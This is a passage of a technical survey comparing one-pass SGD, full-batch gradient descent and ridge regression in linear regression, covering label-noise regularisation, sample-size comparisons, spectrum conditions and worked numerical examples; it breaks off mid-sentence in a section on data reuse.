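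SGD does not always have an advantage either. In an experiment with 48 examples, 768 inputs and four nonzero true weights, Sanyal and colleagues found that GD and SGD with batches of 12 both recovered the true weights poorly at a large stepsize. SGD with batches of 4 did no better at a smaller stepsize. An altered update that gives the largest gain to coordinates with small gradients came much closer to the true weights.

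### Label noise added on purpose

Sampling noise vanishes at an interpolator, so its push towards sparsity stops there, but noise added to the labels persists. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studies SGD that adds +δ or −δ at random to the label at every step, in a model with w_i = v_i². It explains the effect of this noise with a random walk that multiplies v by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability. The mean of v never changes, but one step up and one step down together multiply v by 1 − η². With η = 0.1, a typical path falls from 1 to about 0.007 in 1,000 steps, while rare large values keep the mean at 1. Noise proportional to a parameter therefore drives that parameter towards zero unless the gradient counteracts it.

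HaoChen and colleagues' theorem assumes standard normal inputs and r true weights equal to 1, with all others zero. If n is at least of order r², up to logarithms, SGD with added label noise and a stepsize that falls in three stages recovers the true weights with probability at least 0.9, however large the initialisation. Without noise, GD from a large initialisation converges to a dense interpolator. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate does not help, because it does not shrink along with the parameters. HaoChen and colleagues prove that the corresponding diffusion has no proper stationary distribution, even when the true weights are all zero.

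The theorem needs very large noise, with δ at least of order α²d². For α = 1 and d = 100 that is 10,000, up to logarithms, while the labels themselves have a standard deviation of √r. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, removed this requirement for a continuous-time version. They showed that the process implicitly solves a weighted Lasso (least squares with a weighted ℓ1 penalty) and, under conditions on the inputs, finds exactly the nonzero coordinates of the sparse truth. They also found that GD and SGD behave alike once both have label noise, because the added noise soon dominates the sampling noise. These results support noise injection as a regulariser, but they provide little evidence about the effect of drawing one example at a time.

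Pesme and colleagues connect the two kinds of noise through their formula, in which adding label noise increases the training error inside the integral and so lowers α_∞. Too much noise can prevent convergence. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, found a similar pattern in a network with full weight matrices. Label noise first moves training out of the regime in which the parameters barely change, and the weights then align with the true predictor.

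HaoChen and colleagues note that this bias would not appear in plain linear regression. There, label noise enters the update as −γεx regardless of the current weights, so it does not tend to shrink them.

### Sparse solutions when the training labels are noisy

The sparse-recovery results above assume noiseless training labels. HaoChen and colleagues add noise to the labels, but they redraw it at every step, so no weights can fit it. The results show that noise can lead training to a better interpolator of clean data, but they don't establish benign overfitting, which requires fitting noisy labels harmlessly. The formula for α_∞ needs only an interpolator to exist, so it still holds for noisy labels when d exceeds n. The push towards a small ℓ1 norm then has a drawback as well as a benefit.

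When all inputs have equal variance and the true weight vector is sparse, the push can help. *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (2021) shows that the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm has a prediction error of order σ²/log(d/n), which slowly vanishes as d/n grows. For n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, this is about 0.14σ², up to constants. At the same n and d, ŵ adds only about 0.001σ² of noise error but misses 99.9% of the signal variance.

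The comparison reverses on a spectrum that favours ŵ. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (2021) gives an example with five large eigenvalues, about n² tail eigenvalues of 1/n², and σ² = ‖w*‖² = 1. The excess risk of ŵ is at most of order 1/n, whereas that of the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm is at least of order 1/log²n. At n = 10,000 these rates are 0.0001 and 0.012. The ℓ1 solution must fit all the label noise with at most n nonzero weights, while ŵ spreads the noise over the whole tail. If SGD's noise moves a diagonal network towards the ℓ1 solution on such data, it also moves the network away from benign overfitting.

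Under Barzilai and Shamir's conditions for norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2, moving towards ℓ1 preserves more of the signal but requires a longer tail to make the fitted label noise harmless. Suppose that the signal lies in a few head coordinates and that the tail has n³ coordinates of equal variance. A stronger tail shrinks the signal, so benign overfitting requires a variance far below 1/n² per tail coordinate for ℓ2, whereas far below 1/n is enough for ℓ1.5. The guarantee also requires the tail to have, up to logarithms, many more than n coordinates for ℓ2, n^1.5 for ℓ1.5 and n^5.5 for ℓ1.1. The function that a diagonal network minimises is not one of these norms, but it also moves from ℓ2 towards ℓ1 as α shrinks, so SGD's noise probably brings the same trade-off.

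## Is one-pass SGD as good as tuned ridge regression?

Ridge regression limits overfitting with an explicit penalty, so it is the natural yardstick for the claim that one pass of SGD regularises itself. It chooses the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ_i (⟨x_i, w⟩ − y_i)² + ρ‖w‖²,

where ρ ≥ 0 is the penalty. As ρ goes to zero, the solution approaches ŵ. (Some papers leave out the factor 1/n, which makes their penalty n times as large.) Tuned ridge regression is a demanding standard. If the noise is Gaussian and the components of w* are independent Gaussian draws of equal variance, no estimator has a lower average risk.

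### Matching the penalty to the stepsize

The tail of the spectrum already acts on ŵ like a penalty of S/n, where S is the sum of the tail eigenvalues. An explicit penalty adds to it, so the effective penalty is

ρ̃ = ρ + S/n.

The head consists of the directions with eigenvalues above about ρ̃. With w*_i again the component of w* along the i-th eigenvector, the sharp bounds that Wu and colleagues collect give the excess risk of ridge regression, up to constants, as

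ρ̃² Σ_{i≤k*} w*_i²/λ_i + Σ_{i>k*} λ_i w*_i² + σ²D/n, with D = k* + ρ̃⁻² Σ_{i>k*} λ_i².

Replacing ρ̃ with 1/(γn) in these terms gives the bias and label-noise terms of the bound for averaged one-pass SGD, so one pass with stepsize γ corresponds to a penalty of about 1/(γn). In the earlier example with the spectrum i^(-2), n = 10,000 and γ ≈ 0.101, this penalty is about 0.001. Label noise then adds about 0.0025σ² to the risk of ridge regression and 0.0024σ² to that of the averaged iterates.

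The match is this close only when SGD averages all its iterates. If it discards the early ones or keeps only the last, it fits the head much faster than ridge regression does. In a direction whose eigenvalue is ten times the effective penalty, ridge regression leaves 1/11 of the signal error, or 0.8% of the signal variance, while the expected last iterate of SGD leaves e^(-10) of the error, or about two billionths of the variance.

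The two methods also have different lower limits on their effective penalties. For ridge regression the limit is S/n, which matters when the tail is heavy. For SGD, the stepsize limit keeps the effective penalty 1/(γn) above a multiple of tr H/n, and the halving schedule that Wu and colleagues analyse raises this bound by a factor of log n. Since S is only part of tr H, ridge regression can reach every effective penalty that SGD can. SGD can outperform ridge regression by a wide margin only by fitting the head faster, and ridge regression outperforms SGD when the best effective penalty is well below tr H/n.

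### How many more examples SGD needs

Zou and colleagues compared the two bounds only roughly in their paper on benign overfitting and left the comparison of tuned methods to later work. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* supplied it for Gaussian inputs and for SGD that averages the second half of its iterates. The paper asks how many examples SGD needs to match ridge regression on n examples with any penalty. It compares sample sizes because the risk at a fixed sample size can change abruptly with a few more examples. The theorem covers cases in which ridge regression has an excess risk of at most σ². With a suitable stepsize, SGD then has at most a constant multiple of that risk if its number of examples is at least

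(1 + s)·κ·log(a)·n.

Here s = w*ᵀHw*/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, κ = tr H/(nλ_n) measures how far the eigenvalues of H have decayed by the n-th one (or the last one if d < n), and a = κ√(sn).

The factor 1 + s accounts for sampling noise, which acts like extra label noise with variance up to the order of the signal variance. Using 1 + s times as many examples and dividing the stepsize by 1 + s leaves γn and the bias unchanged and reduces the variance by a factor of 1 + s. The factor κ·log a accounts for the stepsize limit. With γ near 1/tr H, SGD needs about tr H/λ_n = κn steps to learn the n-th direction, and running log a times as many steps makes the remaining error small enough.

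The strength of the guarantee depends on κ. For eigenvalues i^(-α) with α ≤ 1, a dimension at most of order n and a constant signal-to-noise ratio, SGD needs at most about log²n times as many examples as ridge regression. The paper describes this as logarithmically more, but the factor is 85 at n = 10,000. For the benign spectrum i^(-1)log^(-2)(i + 1), κ also grows like log²n and is about 290 at n = 10,000. For the spectrum i^(-2), on which one pass beat ŵ most clearly, κ is about 1.6n, so the theorem requires more than n² examples.

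These factors account for the worst w*, and many signals are easier. If s is constant and almost no signal lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues below about tr H/n, up to logarithms, SGD needs no more examples than ridge regression. The paper draws the same conclusion for eigenvalues i^(-α) when w* points in a uniformly random direction. But for α < 1, both risks in its proof are on the order of the signal variance. Always predicting zero also achieves this order, so we can conclude little about learning from this case.

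### A problem that favours SGD

The same paper constructs a Gaussian problem on which ridge regression with any penalty needs on the order of n²/log²n examples to match SGD trained on n examples. The covariance has one eigenvalue of 1 and about n² eigenvalues of 1/(n·log n), and w* has length σ and lies along the first eigenvector. For n = 10,000, the 10⁸ small eigenvalues are each about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and sum to about 1,086.

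The table gives approximate risks for this problem, calculated from the Gaussian recursion for SGD and the large-sample formula for ridge regression. SGD uses a step size of γ = 1/tr H, or 0.00092, which is three times the limit in the general one-pass bound but stable for Gaussian inputs. The ridge penalties are the best non-negative ones.

| Method | Examples | Setting | Signal variance missed | Excess risk |
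|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, average of last half | 10,000 | γ = 0.00092 | 0.0005% | 0.0002σ² |
| Ridge regression | 10,000 | ρ = 0 | 0.96% | 0.0098σ² |
| Ridge regression | 100,000 | ρ = 0.008 | 0.03% | 0.0007σ² |
| Ridge regression | 1,000,000 | ρ = 0.009 | 0.01% | 0.0002σ² |

On 10,000 examples, SGD's 1/(γn) and the effective penalty of ridge regression are both 0.109, and the difference in risk comes from the head. Ridge regression shrinks the one useful weight by a tenth, even with no explicit penalty, while SGD has almost finished learning it before averaging begins. A negative penalty would cancel part of the shrinkage, but it would also add noise through the tail, and ridge regression's best risk would still be about 0.002σ². With more data, ridge regression can lower its effective penalty more safely. It matches SGD at roughly 900,000 examples, close to the theorem's n²/log²n, which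 is 1.2 million for n = 10,000.

In this problem κ is about n, not of constant order as the theorem also states. A constant κ would place the problem among those where SGD is never much worse than ridge. The claim does hold for Gaussian inputs with another spectrum, which the paper uses for one-hot inputs. That spectrum has one eigenvalue of log n/√n and about n equal eigenvalues that bring the total to 1. κ is then close to 1, and the gap in sample size is similar.

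### The simulations with 200 dimensions

In earlier simulations by Zou and colleagues with d = 200, tuned SGD was comparable to tuned ridge regression, whether it averaged all iterates or only the second half. The six problems combined two spectra, i^(-1) and i^(-2), with three choices of weights w*_i: 1, i^(-1) and i^(-10). Each curve averages 20 runs.

The paper on sample sizes used the same six problems to measure how many examples each tuned method needs to reach the same risk. With w*_i = 1, the least favourable choice for SGD, SGD needed more examples than ridge regression by a nearly constant factor. With w*_i = i^(-10), which puts practically all the signal in the first direction, SGD needed far fewer examples than ridge regression.

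Neither experiment includes a signal that is hard for one-pass SGD to learn. Even with w*_i = 1, the spectrum i^(-2) puts 98% of the signal variance in the first 31 directions. The results therefore support the theorems for signals in the head but do not test the factor κ.

### Signals that one pass cannot reach

A two-weight example from the paper on sample sizes shows why κ cannot be removed. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1/(nκ), and all the signal lies along the second. Least squares without a penalty has an excess risk of order σ²/n, because n examples are plenty for two weights. SGD needs on the order of nκ steps to learn the second weight, because its gradient is tiny.

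The same thing happens with an ordinary spectrum and moderate noise. In the earlier example, the spectrum is i^(-2), n = 10,000, and all the signal lies along the hundredth eigenvector. Ridge regression with ρ = 10⁻⁵ misses about 0.9% of the signal variance, and label noise adds about 0.025σ² to its risk. The last iterate of SGD misses two thirds of the signal variance even at the largest stepsize that the one-pass bound allows. If the signal variance equals σ², the excess risk is about 0.03σ² for ridge regression and at least 0.67σ² for SGD.

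Whether this matters depends on the label noise. More noise makes the best ridge penalty larger, and once that penalty exceeds about tr(H)/n, SGD can match tuned ridge regression. If the noise variance in this example were 100 times the signal variance, even tuned ridge regression could hardly beat predicting zero. One-pass SGD therefore does worst relative to ridge regression when the data contain enough information to learn a direction but n small steps are too few to learn it. The difference is clearest without noise, where least squares recovers w* exactly once n reaches d, while one-pass SGD generally does not.

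Wu and colleagues conclude that without the restriction on κ, neither method is always better. On power-law spectra, SGD can be worse than ridge regression by a power of n when much of the signal lies in the tail, and the reverse can happen when the signal is concentrated in the top directions. The better of the two is always nearly optimal on these spectra.

The advantage of ridge regression also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Each Gaussian example carries a little information about every direction, and ridge regression can combine this information across examples. With one-hot inputs, a coordinate of probability below 1/n is missing from the whole training set with probability at least 1/4, and then no method can learn its weight. For one-hot inputs, the excess risk of tuned SGD is at most a constant multiple of that of ridge regression with the same number of examples, whatever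 w* is.

### Adding a small penalty at the start

*Stochastic gradient descent with initial regularization* (Kahalé, 2026) combines one-pass SGD with ridge regularization. In the first third of the pass, each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − γΛ, as SGD on the ridge objective with penalty Λ would. The rest of the pass is ordinary SGD, and the output is the average of the last third of the iterates. With m = n/3 and Λ = log m/(γm), the extra shrinkage reduces the contribution of the initial weights by a factor of about m.

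Before averaging begins, the penalty removes most of the sampling noise that a strong signal leaves in the tail early in a run. Kahalé's guarantee therefore needs neither Gaussian inputs nor a bound on κ or on the signal-to-noise ratio. It requires only the weaker moment condition E[‖x‖²xxᵀ] ⪯ R²H, for some constant R, and label noise whose variance does not vary too much with the input. If ridge regression uses a penalty ρ at least of order R²/n, the modified SGD has at most about log²n times the excess risk of ridge regression on the same number of examples. With noiseless labels and ρ at least of order R²·log n/n, the factor is constant.

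The initial penalty does not fix the failure on small eigenvalues. Because R² is at least tr H, the guarantee covers only penalties that one pass could already match. For the signal along the hundredth eigenvector, where the best ρ is 10⁻⁵, the theorem's factor exceeds 100,000. A better proof would not help, because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. At every step, the weights averaged over runs are at least as far from w* in each direction as they would be without the penalty.

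Kahalé's experiments are consistent with this. With noiseless labels, 2,000 Gaussian inputs and power-law spectra, ridge regression beat the modified SGD at every sample size up to 2,000, and its best penalties were 10⁻⁶ or smaller. On three real datasets, with kernel regression (linear regression on implicit features), the modified SGD had at most three times the estimated excess risk of tuned ridge regression. On one of these datasets, the best penalties were far below 1/n, so SGD can stay close to ridge regression even without a guarantee. It is still an open question whether plain SGD satisfies a comparable bound under equally weak assumptions.

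## Can one pass of SGD beat full-batch gradient descent on the same data?

One pass of SGD can beat full-batch GD on the same n examples by a factor that grows as a power of n, even if GD stops at the best possible step. This happens only for some covariance spectra, and for many standard ones GD is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor. Wu and colleagues proved both results in their comparison of GD, ridge regression and SGD, released in 2025 and presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

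In this comparison, GD takes t steps with a constant stepsize γ of at most n/‖XXᵀ‖, where ‖XXᵀ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. At these stepsizes, GD approaches the training labels without overshooting them. Only t needs tuning, because a smaller stepsize with proportionally more steps gives about the same predictor. SGD makes one pass over the data with a halving stepsize that starts at 1/(4·tr H) or less, and its last iterate is the predictor. The inputs have independent, light-tailed coordinates after rescaling, and the label noise has mean zero for every input. The results in GD's favour also require a signal variance of at most a constant multiple of σ².

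One method dominates another on a class of problems if its tuned excess risk is never more than a constant factor larger than the other's and is sometimes smaller by a factor that grows as a power of n. If neither dominates, the two are incomparable.

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, had already shown a gap between SGD and GD in general convex optimisation. SGD needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach an excess risk of ε. After the same number of steps, GD can still have constant error, and on some problems it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to match SGD. Running GD for longer closes this gap, but no number of steps closes the gap in the linear regression problem below.

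### GD against ridge regression

Stopped early, GD closely resembles ridge regression. Write A for XXᵀ. After t steps from zero, GD's weights are XᵀM⁻¹Y with

M = A(I − (I − γA/n)^t)⁻¹,

while ridge regression with penalty ρ has M = A + nρI. At the stepsizes allowed here, GD's M lies between half of A + (n/(γt))I and A + (2n/(γt))I, an inequality that Zou and colleagues used in 2022. GD therefore shrinks the weights about as much as a penalty of 1/(γt) would.

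From this, Wu and colleagues derive an upper bound for GD with the same terms as the sharp ridge bound, with 1/(γt) in place of ρ. Comparing this bound with the lower bound for ridge regression gives the dominance result. For every problem in the class and every penalty, there is a stopping time at which GD's excess risk is at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's, with probability at least 1 − exp(−n/c) for a constant c. If the penalty is so small that label noise overwhelms ridge regression, its risk is at least of order σ², and GD can match that by taking no steps.

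Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) had earlier compared GD with ridge regression, with an explicit constant of 1.69, but they averaged over a w* with no preferred direction. Tuned ridge is optimal in that case, so GD could not beat it. For other w*, GD can beat ridge by a power of n because, like SGD, it fits the head exponentially fast until it reaches a limit set by the tail.

GD can also beat one-pass SGD by a power of n, since ridge regression can. In the earlier example with signal along the hundredth eigenvector, ridge regression and a long GD run both learn that signal, but one pass of SGD misses most of it.

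### The limit that the tail sets

A heavy tail, which shrinks the head weights of ridge regression even without a penalty, limits GD too. Let ℓ be the cut-off between head and tail for the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ, and S the sum of the eigenvalues beyond it. If the input coordinates are also symmetric around zero, Wu and colleagues show that for every stopping time, up to constants,

expected excess risk of GD ≥ (S/n)² Σ_{i≤ℓ} w*_i²/λ_i + Σ_{i>ℓ} λ_i w*_i² + σ²·min(D/n, 1).

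The first two terms are the bias of ŵ, and the last is the variance of ridge regression with penalty 1/(γt). Stopping early can thus reduce GD's variance but cannot bring its bias below that of the interpolator. Wu summarises this result in the lecture slides *A Statistical View* as GD's bias being at least that of ordinary least squares.

The proof treats one direction at a time. Let z_i hold the n training values of coordinate i, scaled to unit variance. GD learns the fraction λ_i z_iᵀM⁻¹z_i of that coordinate's weight. Subtracting the direction's own contribution λ_i z_i z_iᵀ from M leaves a matrix M_i, and a standard matrix identity gives

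unlearned fraction = 1/(1 + λ_i z_iᵀM_i⁻¹z_i).

Since M is never smaller than XXᵀ, M_i is at least the part of XXᵀ that comes from the tail, which is about S times the identity. The squared length of z_i is about n, so the unlearned fraction is at least about 1/(1 + nλ_i/S) for every t.

### A problem on which one pass wins

Wu and colleagues use this limit to construct a problem on which GD does poorly. The covariance has one eigenvalue of n^(-0.9) and d − 1 eigenvalues of 1/d, with d at least n². The first weight is n^0.45 and the others are zero, so the signal variance is 1, and σ² is at most 1. The first term of the lower bound is then about (1/n)²·n^0.9·n^0.9 = n^(-0.2), so GD's excess risk is at least of this order at every stopping time. On the same problem, one-pass SGD with initial stepsize 1/(4·tr H) has an excess risk of at most order log n/n.

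A calculation for Gaussian inputs without label noise shows where the gap comes from. Let the tail eigenvalues sum to 1, and let m = nλ_1. All the labels are proportional to the vector z_1. The tail's contribution to XXᵀ is close to the identity, so z_1 is nearly an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue 1 + m. In the interpolator, the first weight accounts for a share m/(1 + m) of every label, and the tail weights supply the remaining 1/(1 + m). The tail's share helps only on the training inputs. On new inputs, the first weight falls short by the fraction 1/(1 + m), and the excess risk is

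1/(1 + m)²

times the signal variance. The useless tail weights add only n/d times as much.

GD approaches this solution from below. After t steps it has fitted a fraction f = 1 − (1 − γ(1 + m)/n)^t of every label, and its first weight is f·m/(1 + m) times the true one. That weight rises with t, so stopping early only makes the predictor worse. GD stops learning because its training errors reach zero while the first weight is still too small.

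One-pass SGD does not have this problem. Its tail weights are combinations of earlier examples, whose tail parts are nearly orthogonal to that of the next example, so they contribute almost nothing to the next prediction. The error on a fresh example therefore shows how far the first weight still is from its true value. Each step with stepsize γ multiplies the expected error in that weight by 1 − γλ_1, and after n steps the excess risk is about

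e^(−2γm)

times the signal variance. For m = 10 and γ = 1/2, this is 0.00005, against 0.0083 for ŵ. Sampling noise changes little here. With n = 10,000 and d = 10⁸, the Gaussian recursion puts its contribution through the tail at about 0.0000025. With-replacement SGD gains nothing in this way, because its average risk is never below GD's.

The gap also disappears in fixed design, where the test inputs are the training inputs. The part of the labels that comes from the tail then does not increase the error, and the signal GD has not fit shrinks exponentially with t.

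The next table adds label noise with variance 1, equal to the signal variance. It uses n = 10,000, d = 10⁸ and the same approximations. The SGD column is for the last iterate with the best constant stepsize up to 1/2. The general one-pass theorem doesn't cover this whole range, but SGD is stable across it for Gaussian inputs.

| m = nλ_1 | Excess risk of GD, best stopping time | Excess risk of one-pass SGD |
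|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0069 |
| 10 | 0.0084 | 0.0003 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

SGD clearly beats GD only for intermediate values of m. When m is well below log n, one pass is too short to learn the first weight. When m is above about √n, the shrinkage adds less to GD's error than the label noise does.

In the problem of Wu and colleagues, m is n^0.1, which is about 2.5 at n = 10,000. Their halving schedule learns much more slowly than a constant stepsize of 1/2. At this sample size, SGD with the halving schedule misses about 76% of the signal variance, while GD misses about 8%. SGD overtakes GD only at about 5 billion examples with a constant stepsize of 1/4, and only beyond 10²⁹ with the halving schedule. The theorem is correct about rates, but the exponents alone don't show how large n must be before SGD wins.

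The gap appears much earlier in other problems. In the Gaussian problem where SGD far outperformed ridge regression in the previous section, m is 9.2 after dividing by the tail sum. By the argument above, GD's excess risk there is at least about 0.0096σ² at every stopping time, compared with 0.0002σ² for SGD.

### Batch methods that avoid the limit

The lower bound does not apply to every batch method, or even to every GD stepsize. In the same problem, a single GD step from zero with γ = 1/λ_1 sets the first weight almost exactly right, because the average squared value of the first coordinate is close to λ_1. For m = 10, this stepsize is 10% above the theorem's limit, and the step overshoots the training labels by 10%. With n = 10,000 and the label noise from the table, the calculated excess risk is about 0.0003, the same as for SGD. Wu and colleagues conjecture that GD with such oscillating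 stepsizes dominates ridge regression, even when the ridge penalty is allowed to be negative.

A negative penalty counteracts the same shrinkage. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) reviews earlier work in which negative penalties are optimal when the signal-to-noise ratio is high and w* is well aligned with the covariance, as it is in this problem.

Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*, examine how general the limit is. They study methods that multiply each eigendirection of the sample covariance by a factor between 0 and 1 that never falls as the sample eigenvalue grows. This family includes GD, ridge regression and principal component regression (PCR), which keeps the directions with eigenvalues above a threshold and runs least squares on them. PCR dominates the family, and on some problems its risk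 is smaller than that of GD and ridge regression by a factor of order √n. But every member has at least the interpolator's bias, so none converges faster than n^(-0.2) on the hard problem. One-pass SGD is outside the family because its output depends on the order of the examples.

Kim and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds for GD that match up to constants at every stopping time. Wu and colleagues' lower bound left out the error from stopping before the head is learned, and it included only the tail beyond the interpolator's cut-off ℓ. The relevant cut-off for stopped GD is at level 1/(γt), which comes earlier and so leaves more of the spectrum in the tail.

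*De-floored Principal Component Regression* (Zhao, 2026) explains why ordinary PCR fails on the hard problem. The tail adds nearly the same amount a = S/n to every eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. A direction whose true strength is s then appears with strength s + a, and least squares recovers only the share s/(s + a) of its weight. With s = λ_1, this is the m/(1 + m) from above. Zhao estimates a from the small eigenvalues of the sample covariance and subtracts it from the large ones. When the tail's contribution is nearly uniform and as large as the head's, the risk of the corrected method becomes negligible compared with that of the best ordinary PCR. In the table's m = 10 row, the correction would leave an excess risk of about 0.0001, lower than SGD's.

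SGD's advantage over GD therefore comes from measuring each error on an example that has not yet influenced the weights, not from the randomness of its gradients. A batch method that corrects for each example's influence on the weights can do as well.

### Spectra on which GD never loses by much

If the tail is light, GD learns the head as fast as SGD does. Wu and colleagues prove this with the upper bound for GD mentioned earlier, which holds for at most a constant multiple of n steps. Here k* counts the eigenvalues above about 1/(γt), and D is the effective dimension of one-pass SGD with t in place of n. The signal term of the bound also contains the order-1 effective dimension,

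D_1 = k* + γt Σ_{i>k*} λ_i,

which weights the tail by its eigenvalues instead of their squares and is never smaller than D, up to constants. The excess risk of GD is at most, up to constants,

a bias like that of SGD + (head signal variance)·(D/n + D_1²/n²) + σ²D/n.

The terms with D have counterparts in the SGD bound, but the term with D_1 does not. After t steps, the tail part of a training input can account for up to about a fraction γtS/n of that input's own label, where S is now the sum of the eigenvalues after the k*-th. This fraction is the tail's contribution to D_1/n. D instead measures how much the fitted noise affects new inputs, and a long, flat tail keeps this effect small.

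D_1 can be much larger than D. In the example with m = 10, n = 10,000 and 10⁸ tail eigenvalues, n steps with γ = 1/4 give D ≈ 1.06 and D_1 ≈ 2,500. On the spectrum i^(-2) with γ ≈ 0.101, the same number of steps gives D ≈ 42 and D_1 ≈ 63. The extra term D_1²/n² is then about 0.00004, which is negligible at 1% of D/n.

A condition on the spectrum keeps D_1 close to D. For some constant C and every threshold μ below λ_1, it requires

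Σ_{λ_i<μ} λ_i ≤ C·μ·(number of eigenvalues above μ).

The eigenvalues must therefore fall fast enough that the sum of those below any threshold is small, without a large gap followed by a long plateau. Exponential spectra satisfy the condition, as do power laws i^(-a) with a > 1, for which C is about 1/(a − 1). Under this condition, D_1 is at most (1 + C)·D. Since the signal variance is at most a constant multiple of σ², the extra term is at most a constant times σ²D/n.

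On these spectra, for every w* and every SGD stepsize up to 1/(4·tr H), GD has a stopping time at which its excess risk is at most a constant times that of SGD. The constant depends on C, the distribution of the inputs and the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, and Wu and colleagues do not compute it. The bound holds with probability 1 − exp(−k*/c), which is a weak guarantee when the head has only a few directions. The theorem guarantees only that a good stopping time exists, so in practice one would have to find it with held-out data.

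### Rates on power-law spectra

GD is also sometimes much better than SGD on these spectra. Wu and colleagues measure this under two standard conditions. The capacity condition bounds the eigenvalues λ_i by a multiple of i^(-a), with a > 1. The source condition bounds Σ_i λ_i^(1−2r)·w*_i² by a constant, with r ≥ 0. A larger r means the signal is more concentrated in the top directions. With σ² = 1, the worst-case excess risks over this class of problems are as follows, without constants or logarithms.

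| Method | r < (a−1)/(2a) | (a−1)/(2a) ≤ r ≤ 1 | r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | n^(−2a/(1+2a)) |
| One-pass SGD | n^(−2r) | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) |
| GD | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) |
| Best possible for any method | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) | n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) |

The whole table follows from a trade-off between label noise and missed signal. Let μ be the effective penalty, about 1/(γt) for GD and 1/(γn) for one-pass SGD. About μ^(−1/a) eigenvalues exceed μ, so label noise adds about μ^(−1/a)/n to the risk. Under the source condition, the signal the estimator misses adds at most about μ^(2r). The two errors balance at μ = n^(−a/(1+2ar)), which gives the common rate.

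GD can reach any μ by running longer, but one pass of SGD can't go much below μ = 1/n. When r < (a−1)/(2a), the best μ is smaller than 1/n, so SGD leaves signal variance of up to n^(−2r) unfitted. Ridge regression's rate is instead limited when r > 1, because its error in the head is never much below a constant times μ², even if the signal is so concentrated that μ^(2r) is far smaller.

For a = 2 and r = 0.1, r is below the threshold (a−1)/(2a) = 0.25, so SGD is in its weak range. Its worst-case risk is n^(−0.2), whereas GD achieves n^(−0.286). Ignoring constants, SGD's risk is 0.16 and GD's is 0.072 at 10,000 examples, and they fall to 0.063 and 0.019 at a million. GD needs γt of about 520,000 to reach its rate at n = 10,000, which takes about 1.7 million steps with γ = 1/(2·tr H) for the spectrum i^(−2).

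For a = 2 and r = 2, where the signal is concentrated, SGD and GD both achieve a rate of n^(−0.889), while ridge regression achieves only n^(−0.8). At n = 10,000, these rates are about 0.0003 and 0.0006.

### Where benign overfitting is possible, GD can lose

The spectrum condition that prevents GD from losing to one-pass SGD by a power of n also rules out benign overfitting by ŵ. The head of ŵ ends at the first k where r_k, the tail sum divided by the largest tail eigenvalue, reaches bn. The spectrum condition implies that r_k is at most Ck at that point, so the head contains at least bn/C directions, which gives ŵ a variance of order σ². This argument does not apply if the cut-off is zero, but ŵ then has no head and learns almost none of the signal.

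The connection arises because GD fits signal and label noise in the same way. A tail that lets ŵ fit label noise without harming predictions therefore also absorbs part of the signal, which then doesn't improve predictions as it should.

However, GD does as well as SGD, up to a constant, on some spectra that permit benign overfitting. The standard infinite-dimensional example, i^(-1)log^(-2)(i), violates the condition because D_1/D grows like log k*, but the upper bound for GD requires only that D_1²/n² be at most a constant times D/n. On this spectrum D_1 is about k*·log k*, and k*·log²k* is about γt, which is at most of order n. The extra term is therefore at most of order D/n, and GD again matches SGD up to a constant. This suggests that GD can do worse than SGD by a power of n only when the spectrum has a gap, with a few strong directions and then a long tail of much weaker ones.

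That also explains how GD can be optimal in the worst case over the power-law class and still have higher excess risk than SGD on individual problems in it. The class's capacity condition only bounds the eigenvalues from above, so the spectrum can have gaps. Wu and colleagues adapt their hard problem to this class by changing the tail eigenvalues to d^(−a), with d = n^(1.8/(2a−1)). SGD with a suitable stepsize then has excess risk of order 1/n, up to logarithms, while GD has excess risk at least of order n^(−(4a−3.8)/(2a−1)). For a = 1.1, the tail has n^1.5 directions and the lower bound for GD is of order n^(−0.5).

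The gap closes as a rises to 1.4, where the tail also shrinks to n directions and becomes too short for benign overfitting. If the eigenvalues must be bounded above and below by constant multiples of i^(−a), the spectrum has no such gaps, and GD dominates SGD for every a > 1 and every r.

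## Does the way data are reused matter?

On some problems, GD does worse than one pass of SGD because GD keeps measuring its errors on examples it has already fitted. On others, one pass of SGD does worse because n small steps are too few. Running SGD for more than n steps might combine the advantages of both, but it requires reusing examples, either by sampling with replacement or by reshuffling the training set for every epoch. The choice between these two methods can determine whether SGD is able to outperform GD.

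### Why a shuffled epoch does not follow GD

With two training examples whose one-dimensional inputs are 1 and 0, noiseless labels and a stepsize of 0.5, an SGD step on the first example halves the error in the weight, and a step on the second leaves it unchanged. A shuffled epoch contains one step of each kind, so it multiplies the error by 0.5 in either order. Each GD step multiplies the error by 0.75, so two steps multiply it by 0.5625. Each step of with-replacement SGD multiplies it by 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, which gives the same average as GD. The average squared error after two steps is 0.25 of its initial value for the shuffled epoch, 0.32 for GD and 0.39 for with-replacement SGD. The theorem that sampling noise only adds error to GD therefore does not cover shuffled epochs.

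The same calculation works in any dimension. Two successive GD steps multiply the error relative to ŵ by (I − γĤ)², and so do two with-replacement steps on average. Two steps within an epoch multiply it on average by

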